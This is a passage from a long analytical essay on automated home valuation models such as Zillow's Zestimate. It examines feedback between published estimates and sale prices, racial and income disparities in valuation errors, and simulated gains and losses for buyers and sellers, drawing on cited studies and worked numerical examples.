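When the model's measured error falls, people rely on its predictions more, which lowers the measured error again. The table follows two of Malik and Manzoor's hypothetical cases, in which people's own valuations of million-dollar homes are typically off by $10,000. The true error is assumed to stay constant.

| Round | Reliance, less accurate model | Measured error | Reliance, more accurate model | Measured error |
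|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0 | $20,000 | 0 | $14,100 |
| 1 | 0.20 | $16,000 | 0.33 | $9,400 |
| 2 | 0.28 | $14,400 | 0.53 | $6,700 |
| 3 | 0.33 | $13,500 | 0.69 | $4,300 |
| 4 | 0.35 | $12,900 | 0.84 | $2,200 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | $10,000 | 1 | $0 |

In the first case, they set the true error at about $18,700, so the provider ends up reporting about half that. In the second, people give up their own judgement entirely, and prices always match the model's estimates. The more accurate model does more damage because people come to trust it faster.

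An equilibrium is a level of reliance that produces a measured error that justifies it. Full reliance always qualifies. If the number of sales in each group is large, any other equilibrium must satisfy

$$\alpha(1-\alpha) = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\hat\sigma_0^2}$$

where σ̂₀ is the measured error before publication. The left side can't exceed one quarter. So if the model's measured error before publication is less than twice people's own error, full reliance is the only equilibrium.

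Zillow seems to meet that condition easily. Its median error for homes off the market is about 7 percent, while older surveys put people's own errors at 5 to 16 percent. Even allowing for the different measures of error behind these figures, the model predicts nearly full reliance. But Malik and Manzoor themselves measured an average reliance of only 15 percent in 2019, thirteen years after Zillow launched the Zestimate.

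To explain the difference, they offer a multiplier for how many people use the estimate and how much they trust it. If people's own error and the model's measured error were equal, the multiplier would have to be about 0.3 to give a reliance of 15 percent. Reliance could then never exceed 30 percent unless trust grew for another reason. Their mechanism also weakens if people know about the loop. In the first case, people who used the true error would settle at a reliance of about 22 percent instead of 50.

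### When sellers lose

Higher reliance has a benefit as well as a cost. A shared estimate reduces disagreement between buyers and sellers, but it also passes the model's error to everyone. Malik and Manzoor write the resulting error in sale prices as

$$E\left[(p-v)^2\right] = c\,(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_e^2 + \alpha^2\sigma_z^2(\alpha)$$

Suppose people and the model both make typical errors of $10,000, and *c* is 1/6. Without the model's estimates, sale prices typically miss the underlying value by about $4,100, because bargaining removes much of the disagreement. At 15 percent reliance on the model, they miss by about $3,800. Above about 29 percent, sale prices are less accurate than they would be without estimates, and at full reliance they typically miss by $10,000.

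For a seller who cares only about the average outcome, more reliance is still better in this model. It shortens the costly process of finding out what buyers will pay, and the errors are as likely to be in the seller's favour as against. Sellers who dislike risk can lose, because their home may happen to be one that the model undervalues. At full reliance they are worse off than without estimates if

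$$\frac{\sigma_z}{\sigma_e} > \sqrt{\Omega} + \frac{2\Gamma}{a}$$

again for a large number of sales. Here *a* is the seller's aversion to risk, Γ measures how much uncertainty reduces the average payoff, and Ω measures how much it makes the payoff vary. Both Γ and Ω rise with the cost of keeping a home on the market, so the sellers most likely to lose are cautious people who could have afforded to wait.

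Full reliance on the model is the only equilibrium when σ*_z*/σ*ₑ* is below about 1.96. For this equilibrium to leave sellers worse off, the ratio must also exceed the right side of the inequality. The model must therefore be accurate enough that everyone relies on it but less accurate than the bargaining it replaces. Both conditions can hold only if the right side is below about 1.96, and Malik and Manzoor do not show that they hold for real sellers.

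They agree with Fu and colleagues that a temporary mistake about one home fades, but in their model the provider's overconfidence grows. They expect no general price bubble because errors are not correlated across homes. A small submarket, such as mid-sized homes in one Austin neighbourhood, could still stay mispriced after a dozen unusually high sales if confidence in the estimates rose faster than their errors faded. Eventually homes there would become too hard to sell at the estimated prices, and people would stop trusting the estimates. The equations do not cover that correction or show how long it would take.

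### What happened in June 2021

Zillow announced a major update of its model on June 15, 2021. Malik and Manzoor compared the three months before with the three months after. The average error fell from 4.36 to 3.41 percent, and the 95th-percentile error fell from 23.41 to 16.37 percent. Yet the range that Zillow displays around each estimate widened from 22.69 to 24.66 percent of the estimate. They suggest that the old ranges may have been too narrow and that Zillow corrected them.

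Malik and Manzoor add that this only makes overconfidence plausible and does not confirm their model. They are right to be cautious, because Zillow could have changed what share of sales the range was supposed to contain, and ranges can be too narrow for reasons unrelated to feedback. The longer trend also fits the mechanism poorly. Measured errors had been falling over time, which should have narrowed the displayed ranges, but they found no similar trend in the ranges.

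### Do public estimates only push prices up?

Silaghi and colleagues at the Florida Institute of Technology propose that public estimates were a major cause of the long rise in US house prices that coincided with Zillow's prominence. In their model, an estimate is the sum of a building value and a location value, and the provider updates only the location value after sales. Homes in the model always sell at the higher of the estimate and the owner's valuation.

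Suppose a home has a location value of $100,000 and a building worth $200,000. If the model values the building at only $190,000, the home still sells for $300,000 because buyers who visit can see that the building is worth more. The model wrongly attributes the extra $10,000 to the location and raises its estimates for nearby homes. If the model instead values the building at $210,000, the home sells for $310,000. This matches the model's estimate, but a neighbour concludes that prices have risen and asks for $10,000 more. When the neighbour's home sells above its estimate, the model raises the location value. Both errors therefore push prices up, and do so again with later sales.

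In simulations of a town of about a million homes, larger valuation errors led to faster price growth. But under the simulations' rules, errors can only raise prices, so the results show that the mechanism is consistent, not that it operates in real markets. Silaghi and colleagues did not test the mechanism on actual sales.

The matched sales that Malik and Manzoor studied contradict the assumption that homes sell at the higher of the two values. If the assumption were right, homes whose estimates averaged 7.1 percent too high would have sold for about 7.1 percent more than homes whose estimates were too low, but they sold for only 2.2 percent more.

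The endless rise also depends on owners in the simulated town relying entirely on the model's estimates for the location value. Real buyers can compare those estimates with their incomes, rents and prices in the next town. Silaghi and colleagues accept that a shortage of money could stop the rise, but they leave such limits out of the simulation.

A milder version is more plausible, since buyers and sellers seem to accept high estimates more readily than low ones. Suppose reliance is 0.2 when an estimate is too high and 0.1 when it is too low, and errors of $10,000 in each direction are equally common. Sale prices would at first average $500 too high. Repeated retraining on sale prices would raise the excess to about $590, where it would level off. So the asymmetry could make homes slightly more expensive without pushing prices up indefinitely.

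The timing is weak evidence too. Zillow launched the Zestimate in 2006, shortly before the housing collapse of 2007–08, so public estimates don't prevent prices from falling. Silaghi and colleagues limit their claim to sellers' markets, where many buyers compete for few homes. But prices tend to rise in such markets with or without estimates.

### The same mistake at every retraining

The evidence that errors fade is about disturbances that happen once. In the simulation by Fu and colleagues, the model makes no new mistakes after week 21, whereas a model whose records always omit the same park would keep making them.

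Suppose the model values one group of homes 5 points below the average of recent prices every week. The estimated coefficients imply that between 11 and 72 percent of each week's shortfall carries over to the next, depending on the mix of asking and sale prices, and the model then adds another 5 points. The shortfall in the estimates settles at between 5.6 and 17.8 points. Sale prices end up between 0.6 and 2 percent too low, or roughly $1,600 to $5,100 on a $250,000 home, and stay there for as long as the model keeps making the mistake.

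Averaging estimates across homes wouldn't help much, because the homes share the mistake and it doesn't cancel. Hiding estimates wouldn't help much either. An owner who follows a low estimate also asks for less, so the estimate and the asking price may look consistent, and Zillow would have less reason to hide the estimate.

The pandemic test cannot detect a long-standing error of this kind. Fu and colleagues subtract each zip code's 2019 results when they measure the shock, and give each neighbourhood its own constant when they compare prices. Both steps remove any undervaluation that was the same before and after March 2020. This is sensible when studying a temporary shock, but their finding that errors do not propagate persistently therefore applies only to temporary errors. Silaghi and colleagues make a related objection, that the pandemic was outside the feedback loop.

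Malik and Manzoor don't settle the question either, because they assume that errors within a group of similar homes are independent. Independent errors mostly cancel when the model averages the group's sales. But if the model undervalued every home in the group for the same reason, averaging would not reduce that error.

### Data that could settle it

To find persistent errors, researchers would need the estimate people saw before each home was listed, its sale price and the model version, over several retrainings. They would also need to record whether each estimate was too high or too low. If a neighbourhood's estimates were too low under successive versions, the model would be repeating a mistake.

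Researchers could not tell from these errors alone how much the mistake had lowered sale prices, because the measured error can be the same however much people rely on the model. A revision of the model could help if it raises the estimates in one neighbourhood but not in a similar one. If the revision corrected a lasting mistake, sale prices in the first neighbourhood should rise and stay higher. If it introduced a temporary error, they should return to their old level after the next few retrainings.

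The same records could test the other explanations. If overconfidence is growing, reliance on the estimates should rise between major revisions, and the share of valuations within the displayed range should fall, counting only those by valuers who had not seen the estimate. If errors in both directions push prices up, prices should rise faster in neighbourhoods with larger errors than in similar ones with smaller errors, even where overestimates and underestimates balance.

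Zillow has the estimates, but outsiders have to collect them page by page and may lack the sale prices, as in Austin. Fu and colleagues call for more data sharing so that researchers can study and prevent any persistent errors.

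## Which neighbourhoods get larger valuation errors

When a house-price model repeats a mistake each time it is retrained, the neighbourhoods with the largest errors could lose the most. Most studies of American cities find larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-White ones, but one provider's studies of its own model find no difference. Both sides argue about "bias", a word that can mean several different faults.

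Suppose four identical houses in one neighbourhood each sell for $200,000. A model that estimates $190,000 for all of them is too low on average. A model that estimates $170,000, $190,000, $210,000 and $230,000 is right on average, but its estimates are scattered and miss by an average of $20,000, or 10 percent. A model that estimates $200,000 for each house has no error. But if buyers avoid Black neighbourhoods, and these houses would otherwise sell for $250,000, this model has correctly predicted a price that discrimination lowered.

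Adding $10,000 to every estimate would correct the model whose estimates are consistently too low, but it wouldn't reduce the scatter in the other model's estimates. Comparing estimates with sale prices reveals both faults, but it can't reveal discrimination in the sale prices themselves.

### A $15,000 error on two houses

A valuation that is $15,000 too low is off by 5 percent for a house that sells for $300,000 and by 15 percent for a house that sells for $100,000.

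The first house matches the earlier mortgage example, in which the buyer needed $72,000 in cash instead of $60,000, or 20 percent more. At the same 80 percent lending limit, the buyer of the second house needs $32,000 instead of $20,000, or 60 percent more. Percentage error is therefore usually the better guide to hardship in lending. But in property tax, a $15,000 over-assessment adds the same dollar amount to either house's bill.

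### The Urban Institute's studies

The Urban Institute, a US think tank, published its first study of the subject in December 2020, comparing automated estimates with sale prices in majority-Black and majority-White census tracts around Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, D.C. According to Mortgage Professional America's *Exhaustive study yielded no racial or ethnic bias, officials assert*, the researchers found no systematic evidence that the estimates were too low in either group. The average error in dollars was larger in majority-White neighbourhoods, but the percentage error was larger in majority-Black ones. Brown and Engler put the percentage error in majority-Black neighbourhoods at about twice that in majority-White ones, and add that it fluctuated more over time.

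For both findings to hold, prices in the two groups must have differed a great deal. Approximately,

$$\frac{\text{percentage error}_B}{\text{percentage error}_W} = \frac{\text{dollar error}_B}{\text{dollar error}_W} \times \frac{\text{price}_W}{\text{price}_B}$$

where *B* and *W* stand for majority-Black and majority-White neighbourhoods. The left side is about 2 and the ratio of dollar errors is below 1, so typical prices in the majority-White neighbourhoods must have been more than twice as high. Neal, Zhu and Young (2021), in *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, also attribute the gap to consistently lower sale prices.

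A neighbourhood's majority race still predicted the percentage error after the researchers controlled for property differences, neighbourhood conditions and turnover. Mortgage Professional America does not list price among the controls, so low prices could also explain part of the remaining gap.

*Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2022) was the institute's follow-up study. It covered Atlanta and Memphis and added data on property condition from the firm Cape Analytics, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. After controlling for condition, the percentage error was still up to 5 points higher in majority-Black neighbourhoods. The study's machine-learning models were becoming more accurate, but the disparity remained.

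The gap was especially wide in Atlanta, where *To Err Is Automated* (Neal, Perry and Zhu) reports errors of 12.5 percent in majority-White neighbourhoods and 31.1 percent in majority-Black ones for sales in 2018. In majority-Black neighbourhoods that federal maps had once marked as poor places to lend, the error was 43.1 percent. These figures are far above the 7.2 percent median error that Zillow publishes for homes off the market. If they are averages, a few very cheap sales could account for much of the difference. For example, a house estimated at $100,000 that sells for $40,000 has an error of 150 percent.

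HouseCanary, which sells automated valuation models (AVMs), published a rebuttal of the Urban Institute's work. Brown and Engler agree that the rebuttal identified some shortcomings, but in 2023 they still considered the institute's reports the best public analyses of the subject.

Zillow's estimates show a similar pattern by income. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* describes the Zestimate as systematically more accurate in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Brown and Engler cite an analysis of 4,000 homes in Pittsburgh in which Zestimates were more uncertain in low-income neighbourhoods.

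### Why some neighbourhoods are harder to value

If a model misses by the same number of dollars everywhere, its percentage error is larger where prices are low. According to MReport, a mortgage trade publication, the Urban Institute's 2020 study also attributed errors to automated valuation models (AVMs) historically ignoring a property's condition and needing enough comparable sales nearby.

Missing data on the condition of houses cause larger valuation errors where condition varies more. Suppose the houses on one street look identical in the records, but half are renovated and sell for $140,000, while the rest need work and sell for $80,000. A model without condition data estimates $110,000 for each, which undervalues the renovated houses by 21 percent and overvalues the others by 38 percent. On a newer estate where houses sell for between $290,000 and $310,000, an estimate of $300,000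 for every house is wrong by about 3 percent at most.

The number of sales has a smaller effect than one might expect. Suppose prices of homes that look alike in the records typically differ from their average by σ percent, and the model estimates each home at the average of *n* such sales. If the differences are independent, the typical error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With σ at 20 percent, the typical error is 20.4 percent with 25 sales and 22.4 percent with only four. If σ is 8 percent, either because the data include the houses' condition or because the houses are alike, the error is 8.9 percent even with four sales. But the formula leaves out another effect of scarce sales. A model may have to use older sales or sales from a different kind of neighbourhood, which can make every estimate in the area wrong in the same direction.

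Missing data also pull estimates towards the average price. If a linear model's features explain a share *R*² of the variation in sale prices around a county mean *m*, then homes that sell for *p* have an average estimate of

$$\bar z(p) = m + R^2\,(p - m)$$

If the mean sale price is $250,000 and a model explains 80 percent of the variation in sale prices, homes that sell for $100,000 have an average estimate of $130,000, which is 30 percent too high. Homes that sell for $400,000 have an average estimate of $370,000, which is 7.5 percent too low. As with tax assessments, part of this gap comes from sorting homes by sale price, and the rest arises because the model really does tend to overvalue cheap homes.

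In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) compared tax assessments with sale prices, using 26 million sales from 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. In 98 percent of counties, assessments were higher relative to sale prices for cheaper homes. They then built their own models, first with three property features and then with every feature available. The extra features significantly changed both accuracy and the bias against cheaper homes in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those.

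Adding census data on neighbourhoods, such as income and education but not race, to tax offices' existing assessments lowered the average value in small census areas where more than about 30 percent of residents were Black, and tended to raise it elsewhere. The assessments became more accurate in both groups of areas. The original assessments in the areas with more Black residents were therefore higher, on average, than actual sale prices, contrary to the usual complaint that models undervalue Black neighbourhoods.

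That result may not apply to the Zestimate. Smith and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which only 16 percent of assessment offices used AVMs, so the starting point was often a cruder method. But more accurate models can also overvalue cheaper homes relative to expensive ones. *Fair Property Tax* (Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the type of machine-learning model that the tax assessor uses in Cook County, which includes Chicago. The model explained 89 percent of the variation in prices among sales it had not trained on, yet the ratio of estimate to sale price fell by about 9 percent each time a home's value doubled. It could be about right for a $200,000 home and roughly $9,000 too high for a $100,000 home. Training the model differently on the same data reduced this decline by about half on those sales and by 39 percent on sales from 2025.

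### Why Veros found no difference

Veros, a company that sells AVMs to lenders, reached the opposite conclusion about its own model. Its *Automated Valuation Models Can Help Identify Home Appraisal Bias in Minority Communities* (2022) compares sale prices from December 2021 in 50 Chicago ZIP codes with the model's estimates immediately before each sale. A ZIP code's racial composition had no significant relationship with its median error, the share of homes that the model undervalued by more than 15 percent, or the share that it overvalued by more than 15 percent.

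Veros (2022) extended the study to Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, and again found no relationship. Because it included Atlanta, geography is less likely to explain why the results disagree with the Urban Institute's. Reena Agrawal, who co-wrote the first Veros study, told National Mortgage News that the results may differ because the models do. This is plausible, since providers use different data and methods.

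The measures of error differ too. Suppose a model's valuations are off by 6 percent for nine out of ten homes in each of two neighbourhoods. For the tenth home, the valuation is off by 16 percent in the first neighbourhood and by 106 percent in the second. Both neighbourhoods have a median error of 6 percent, and in both one home in ten has an error of more than 15 percent, so Veros's measures would not distinguish them. An average percentage error would, because it is 7 percent in the first and 16 percent in the second.

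ZIP codes are also usually larger than census tracts, so a single ZIP code may combine mostly Black and mostly White neighbourhoods. With only 50 ZIP codes, a simple correlation has to be about 0.28 or stronger to be statistically significant. A study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about seven times in ten.

The Chicago study's estimated effects on the median error were also small, at most one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point), according to National Mortgage News. If that is the effect of each additional percentage point of Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, going from none to 100 percent would change the error by at most one percentage point. That would be small compared with the Urban Institute's gap of 5 points, but the Chicago study used only one month of sales, so the true gap could be larger. The estimates also controlled for the homes' age, their number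 of rooms and the share sold. These controls help isolate the role of race, but residents are affected by the whole error, including the part due to old houses and scarce sales.

Veros has a commercial interest in the results of its studies, which cover only its own model. The studies are reasonable evidence that large racial gaps in error are avoidable, but they don't show that other providers avoid them.

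### What a model can infer without race

In *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models 2023*, a letter to federal regulators, Veros's chief executive describes automated valuation models as "completely blind" to racial data (Bozorgi, 2023). Bozorgi acknowledges that some models could still reflect bias in their underlying data, but cites a further Veros study that found no sign of such bias from redlining, the historical practice of marking neighbourhoods as bad risks.

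A model's predictions can be correlated with race even when race is not an input. *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025) trained six types of model on 232,057 homes in San Antonio, Texas, without giving them the racial or ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods. One of the models relied heavily on the local unemployment rate and the share of renters, both of which are correlated with race.

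The researchers compared majority non-Hispanic White census tracts with all others. On one measure of how much predictions depend on this division, where zero means no dependence, a random forest scored 0.40, a neural network designed for sequences scored 0.07, and the actual outcomes scored 0.03. The two models had nearly the same typical error, 0.077 and 0.074, so a provider choosing between them by accuracy alone could have ended up with a model that depended much more or much less on this division.

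The San Antonio audit's models predicted the yearly percentage change in the tax office's valuations. The audit used no sale prices, so it does not measure the same thing as the Urban Institute's studies. Predictions can also depend on the type of neighbourhood without being less accurate for some types than for others. The audit is therefore weak evidence about which neighbourhoods get the largest valuation errors, though it is good evidence that the choice of model matters.

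### Are sale prices themselves too low?

All error measurements based on sale prices treat those prices as correct. Perry, Rothwell and Harshbarger challenged that assumption in a 2018 report for the Brookings Institution. They found that median home values were 55 percent lower in majority-Black census tracts than in White ones. Older, smaller homes and neighbourhood features such as school test scores explained part of the difference. After adjustment for these factors, homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were still valued 23 percent lower, or about $48,000 less per home and $156 billion less in total.

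Edward Pinto and Tobias Peter of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reproduced the 23 percent gap but argued that residents' lower buying power and socio-economic status explain much of it. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* sets out their objections and a reply. The table shows the price gaps Brookings reports under different assumptions.

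| Analysis | By | Price gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original adjustments | Brookings | 23% |
| Middle-income neighbourhoods, grouped by income | Pinto and Peter | 16% |
| The same, adjusting only for single-mother households | Pinto and Peter | 9% |
| Original adjustments plus a credit-risk score | Pinto and Peter | 13% |
| The same, plus the share of mortgages with a single borrower | Pinto and Peter | 8% |
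| Original adjustments plus income and education | Brookings | 22% |
| Six alternative models | Brookings | 15–29% |

Brookings replies that the income-group analysis leaves out neighbourhoods with incomes below 70 percent or above 110 percent of their metropolitan area's median, which removes many poor Black and rich White neighbourhoods. With those neighbourhoods included and all the original adjustments kept, the gap was at least 14 percent in every income group. This is a fair objection to treating 16 percent as the national figure. But comparing middle-income neighbourhoods with each other is a reasonable way to separate race from income, and it still shows a gap.

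Pinto and Peter's lowest estimates depend on the credit-risk score and the share of single borrowers. The score comes from a proprietary formula, so outsiders can't check whether it includes race. Brookings also objects that single borrowing is a proxy for race, since 70 percent of approved Black applicants borrow alone, compared with 50 percent of White ones. That correlation alone doesn't rule out the variable, because income is also correlated with race. Including it is justified if single borrowing affects what buyers will pay, but neither side establishes whether it does.

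Another comparison counts against a purely economic explanation. When Brookings added the Hispanic share of residents to its model, the gap was 28 percent for majority-Black neighbourhoods and 15 percent for Hispanic ones. Adjusting for income and education as well reduced the gaps to 23 percent and 3 percent respectively. Pinto and Peter respond that socio-economic status also affects prices where few Black people live. That is true, but it doesn't mean status explains the whole gap elsewhere.

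Brookings calls racial discrimination the best available explanation for the remaining gap. The statistics alone don't support a conclusion that strong, because the gap could also reflect features of homes and streets that the data omit. Adjusting for more variables, such as income and school quality, can also remove part of the effect of past discrimination, which may have lowered residents' incomes or worsened their schools. The evidence supports a substantial price gap between homes that look similar in the data, but how much of it is due to present-day discrimination remains uncertain.

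### An accurate estimate of an unfair price

Suppose discrimination lowers prices in one neighbourhood by 20 percent, so that a house worth $300,000 elsewhere sells there for $240,000. The underlying value *v* is also $240,000, because it includes the effect of buyers' prejudice. A model trained on nearby sales estimates $240,000 and has no error. Yet if a lender caps total debt at 80 percent of the estimate, the owner can borrow up to $192,000, which is $48,000 less than the owner of the same house elsewhere could borrow.

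Brown and Engler argue that models which learn from past prices and locations will invariably carry past bias into future estimates, though they add that the size of this effect is hard to measure. The linear example from earlier gives a rough idea. Suppose buyers stop discriminating, so that *v* rises to $300,000, while the model still estimates $240,000. With a reliance of 0.15, the next house sells for

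$$0.85 \times \$300{,}000 + 0.15 \times \$240{,}000 = \$291{,}000$$

After one retraining, the price rises to about $298,700. With a reliance of 0.5, roughly the figure for the cheapest homes, the first two prices are $270,000 and $285,000. A real model may adjust more slowly because it also uses older sales. The estimate would delay the recovery, but not for long at average reliance. As long as buyers continue to discriminate, their behaviour is the main reason prices stay low.

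Published estimates could even narrow the gap. Suppose buyers still discriminate, but the model uses sales from across the county and estimates $260,000 for the $240,000 house. The estimate fails a strict accuracy test, but at a reliance of 0.15 it raises the sale price to $243,000. *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source* (Yu, 2020), a study of 120,482 home sales around Philadelphia, argues that relying on Zestimates might reduce racial disparities because they give people less biased information.

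The same overestimate in a tax assessment would harm the owner, adding $200 a year to their tax bill at a 1 percent rate. Smith and colleagues call the combination of low sale prices and high taxes a double penalty. They argue that tax offices should bring assessments closer to sale prices even where discrimination has lowered those prices, because owners would at least stop paying tax on more than their homes would sell for.

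## Who gains and who loses from published estimates

Buyers and sellers can benefit from an inaccurate estimate if their own valuations would have been worse. The strongest evidence that they do comes from *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, in which Runshan Fu and four co-authors studied 4,027 homes listed in 140 Pittsburgh neighbourhoods between February and October 2019. They built a structural model (a set of equations for how buyers and sellers make decisions) to compare the market with and without Zestimates.

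INFORMS, which publishes the journal, gives these results:

| Neighbourhoods | Rise in buyer surplus | Rise in seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.94% | 4.36% |
| Poorer | 9.09% | 4.78% |
| Richer | 7.26% | 4.21% |

A buyer's surplus is what the home is worth to them minus what they pay. If a buyer would have paid up to $270,000 for a home and gets it for $250,000, the surplus is $20,000. A 5.94 percent gain in that surplus is about $1,200, much less than 5.94 percent of the house price. Nobody observed Pittsburgh in 2019 without Zestimates, so the gains are simulated and depend on the equations being roughly right.

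### Why a better-informed seller waits

The researchers attribute most of the benefit to sellers' patience. A seller who is more certain of a home's value sets a higher reservation price (the lowest offer they will accept) and waits for a buyer who values the home more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a house gets one offer a month, that waiting costs the owner $4,000 a month, and that a refused buyer doesn't come back. Each offer is equally likely to be $240,000 or $260,000 if demand is high, and $220,000 or $240,000 if demand is low. The first offer is $240,000.

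An owner who knows that demand is high refuses. The $260,000 offer takes two months to arrive on average, which leaves $252,000 after the cost of waiting. An owner who thinks high and low demand equally likely accepts, because waiting is worth only

$$\tfrac14(\$260{,}000) + \tfrac14(\$232{,}000) + \tfrac12(\$240{,}000) - \$4{,}000 = \$239{,}000$$

An offer of $220,000 shows that demand is low. After such an offer, the owner can expect $232,000 and would wait about two more months for $240,000.

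The buyer can gain too, despite paying more. If the buyer who offers $260,000 values the house at $290,000, their surplus is $30,000. The refused buyer, who valued the house at $250,000, would have had a surplus of only $10,000, but loses it and has to keep looking.

### Why a less accurate estimate can help more

Estimates can be less accurate in poorer neighbourhoods and still remove more uncertainty there, because people start out less sure what homes are worth. If the seller's error and the estimate's error are independent and average zero, the best weight *w* to put on the estimate is given by the reliance formula in Malik and Manzoor's model, with the estimate's true error in place of its measured one. The combined valuation then has a typical error of √(1 − *w*) times the seller's own. The errors in the table are invented. Its last two rows show what happens if every estimate in the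 neighbourhood is also 5 percent too low and sellers don't know it.

| | Richer neighbourhood | Poorer neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Error of seller's own valuation | 8% | 20% |
| Error of estimate | 6% | 12% |
| Weight on estimate | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Error of combined valuation | 4.8% | 10.3% |
| Average shift if estimates are 5% too low | −3.2% | −3.7% |
| Error of combined valuation in that case | 5.8% | 10.9% |

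The estimate is half as accurate in the poorer neighbourhood as in the richer one, but it reduces the seller's typical error more, by almost 10 percentage points compared with about 3.

The weight *w* is also the share of the variance in the seller's valuation that the estimate removes, so the benefit depends on how closely sellers follow the estimate. If asking prices move in step with sellers' valuations, the response of 0.58 to 0.73 that Fu and colleagues measured implies a large benefit. The response of about 0.10 that Malik and Manzoor measured implies that estimates reduce the seller's typical error by only about 5 percent.

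Greater initial uncertainty doesn't explain the whole pattern in Pittsburgh. The average rise in buyer surplus, 5.94 percent, is below the figures for both poorer and richer neighbourhoods, so buyers in the middle must have gained less. *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market*, Miller's summary for Carnegie Mellon University of an earlier set of results, also reports the smallest gains in the middle, for sellers as well as buyers. Middle neighbourhoods may have had neither the high initial uncertainty of the poorer ones nor the accurate estimates of the richer ones.

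The researchers conclude that Zestimates reduce socioeconomic inequality. Buy

ers' gains are larger in poorer neighbourhoods as a percentage of their usual surplus, but may be smaller in dollars. For example, if the usual buyer surplus were $8,000 in a poorer neighbourhood and $20,000 in a richer one, the gains would be about $730 and $1,450.

Poorer neighbourhoods would gain further if their Zestimates were as accurate as those in richer neighbourhoods. Param Vir Singh, one of the researchers, told INFORMS that total surplus could then rise by "another 31%". This probably means 31 percent of the existing gain from Zestimates, since a 31 percent rise in the whole surplus would be several times that gain.

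### Homes with the wrong estimate

In the monthly-offers example, an estimate that is too high could lead an owner to refuse $240,000 and wait for a $260,000 offer that never comes. An estimate that is too low could lead the owner of a house in high demand to accept $240,000 too soon. The Pittsburgh results follow the same pattern. According to NYU Stern's *Zillow's Zestimate*, homes with overvalued Zestimates can take longer to sell, and homes with undervalued ones may sell for less, but on average the benefit of reduced uncertainty outweighs both effects.

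Compared with having no Zestimate, buyers of overvalued homes still had a higher surplus in 73 percent of cases, and sellers of undervalued homes still made a higher profit in 44 percent. INFORMS presents both figures as good news, but the second also means that 56 percent of these sellers were no better off, and some or all of them were worse off. In a neighbourhood where nearly every estimate is too low, nearly every seller faces this risk.

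Chung reached the less favourable conclusion that inaccurate estimates can make the market less efficient because people rely on them so heavily. Chung compared homes with overvalued and undervalued Zestimates, which shows the effects of the errors but not whether either group would have done better without an estimate. The Pittsburgh study addresses that question, but only by simulating the market without Zestimates.

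### What the Pittsburgh model leaves out

The researchers assume that the Zestimate is neither too high nor too low on average. This excludes the case that matters most for the feedback loop, in which estimates for a neighbourhood stay too low.

The last two rows of the table on sellers' errors suggest how such a bias could go unnoticed. In the poorer neighbourhood, estimates that are all 5 percent too low raise the typical error of a seller's valuation only from 10.3 to 10.9 percent, still far below the 20 percent without estimates. But they also make valuations 3.7 percent too low on average, whereas the sellers' own errors averaged zero. People who are more uncertain benefit more from an estimate but also adopt more of its bias.

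The model also covers only homes that came up for sale. Only about 5 percent of the homes that Fu and colleagues tracked were listed over 21 months. The other owners got no better match and no higher profit, but a neighbour's sale could still change the estimates for their homes, and through them their credit or tax. A complete account would include these gains or losses.

The Pittsburgh results also don't account for repeated retraining. In them, a seller who accepts too little because of a low Zestimate loses money once, but in practice the low price also becomes a comparable sale for the next owner on the street. Malik and Manzoor describe a trade-off between the direct benefit of showing an estimate for a single home and the indirect harm of showing estimates for all of them. In their view, public estimates replace the judgement of many separate buyers and sellers with "a single correlated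 signal".

Miller reports two further limits that the researchers themselves identify, both concerning competition. The model has no bidding wars. Sellers can learn what a home is worth from rival bids, so an estimate may add less where such bids are common. The model also has buyers look at one home at a time. If they compared several, a seller who held out for more could lose them to another home, and would gain less by waiting. Both omissions probably make the benefit of estimates to sellers look larger than it would be in a busy market.

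### Racial price gaps

In home sales around Philadelphia between May 2017 and May 2019, Yu found that sale prices respond to changes in the Zestimate that are unrelated to the home. Yu's explanation is that a buyer and a seller who disagree can both see the Zestimate and use it to agree on a price. They rely on it more when their private information makes agreement harder.

Yu suggests that this reliance might reduce racial disparities, which fits the earlier example of a house whose price discrimination cut from $300,000 to $240,000. An estimate of $260,000 raised that price by only $3,000 at average reliance, so the effect is probably small. The effect disappears if the model learns the full discount from local sales.

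Yu's data may have a weakness. Fu and colleagues, who discuss Yu's work, warn that earlier studies of the Zestimate relied largely on Zillow's history graphs, which don't necessarily show the figures people saw at the time. This makes it harder to tell how strongly people responded to the estimates. Yu's finding is a good reason not to assume published estimates widen racial gaps, but it is weaker evidence that they narrow them.

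The evidence that private price models can narrow racial gaps is firmer. Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, used differences in when counties in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee moved their housing records from paper to databases. Digital records made it cheaper to value houses by algorithm, and investors who did so entered the market. They came to make about 2 percent of all purchases and 4 percent of purchases from minority sellers.

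Before digitisation, minority-owned homes sold for 5.8 percent less than similar White-owned homes in the same small census area, compared with 3.2 percent less afterwards. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 3.3 percent among buyers who planned to live in the home, and from 8.9 to 1.9 percent among investors who relied on human judgement. Digitisation had no significant effect on the gap in counties that the algorithmic investors did not enter.

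Raymond found no sign that the investors were overpaying for homes with faults that their models missed. The gap remained after controls for how the homes looked in photographs, and the investors earned no lower margins on homes they had bought from minority owners.

Raymond considered whether the investors could have affected what other people paid by forcing rivals to bid more, or through purchases that raised the prices of comparable homes nearby. The gap narrowed mainly for homes whose own records were digital, with little spillover to neighbouring homes whose records weren't, which suggests that the effect came through bidding. Publishing a Zestimate doesn't add a bidder, so Raymond's result doesn't directly apply to it. The weak spillover is also some evidence against large effects through comparable sales, at least in those counties.

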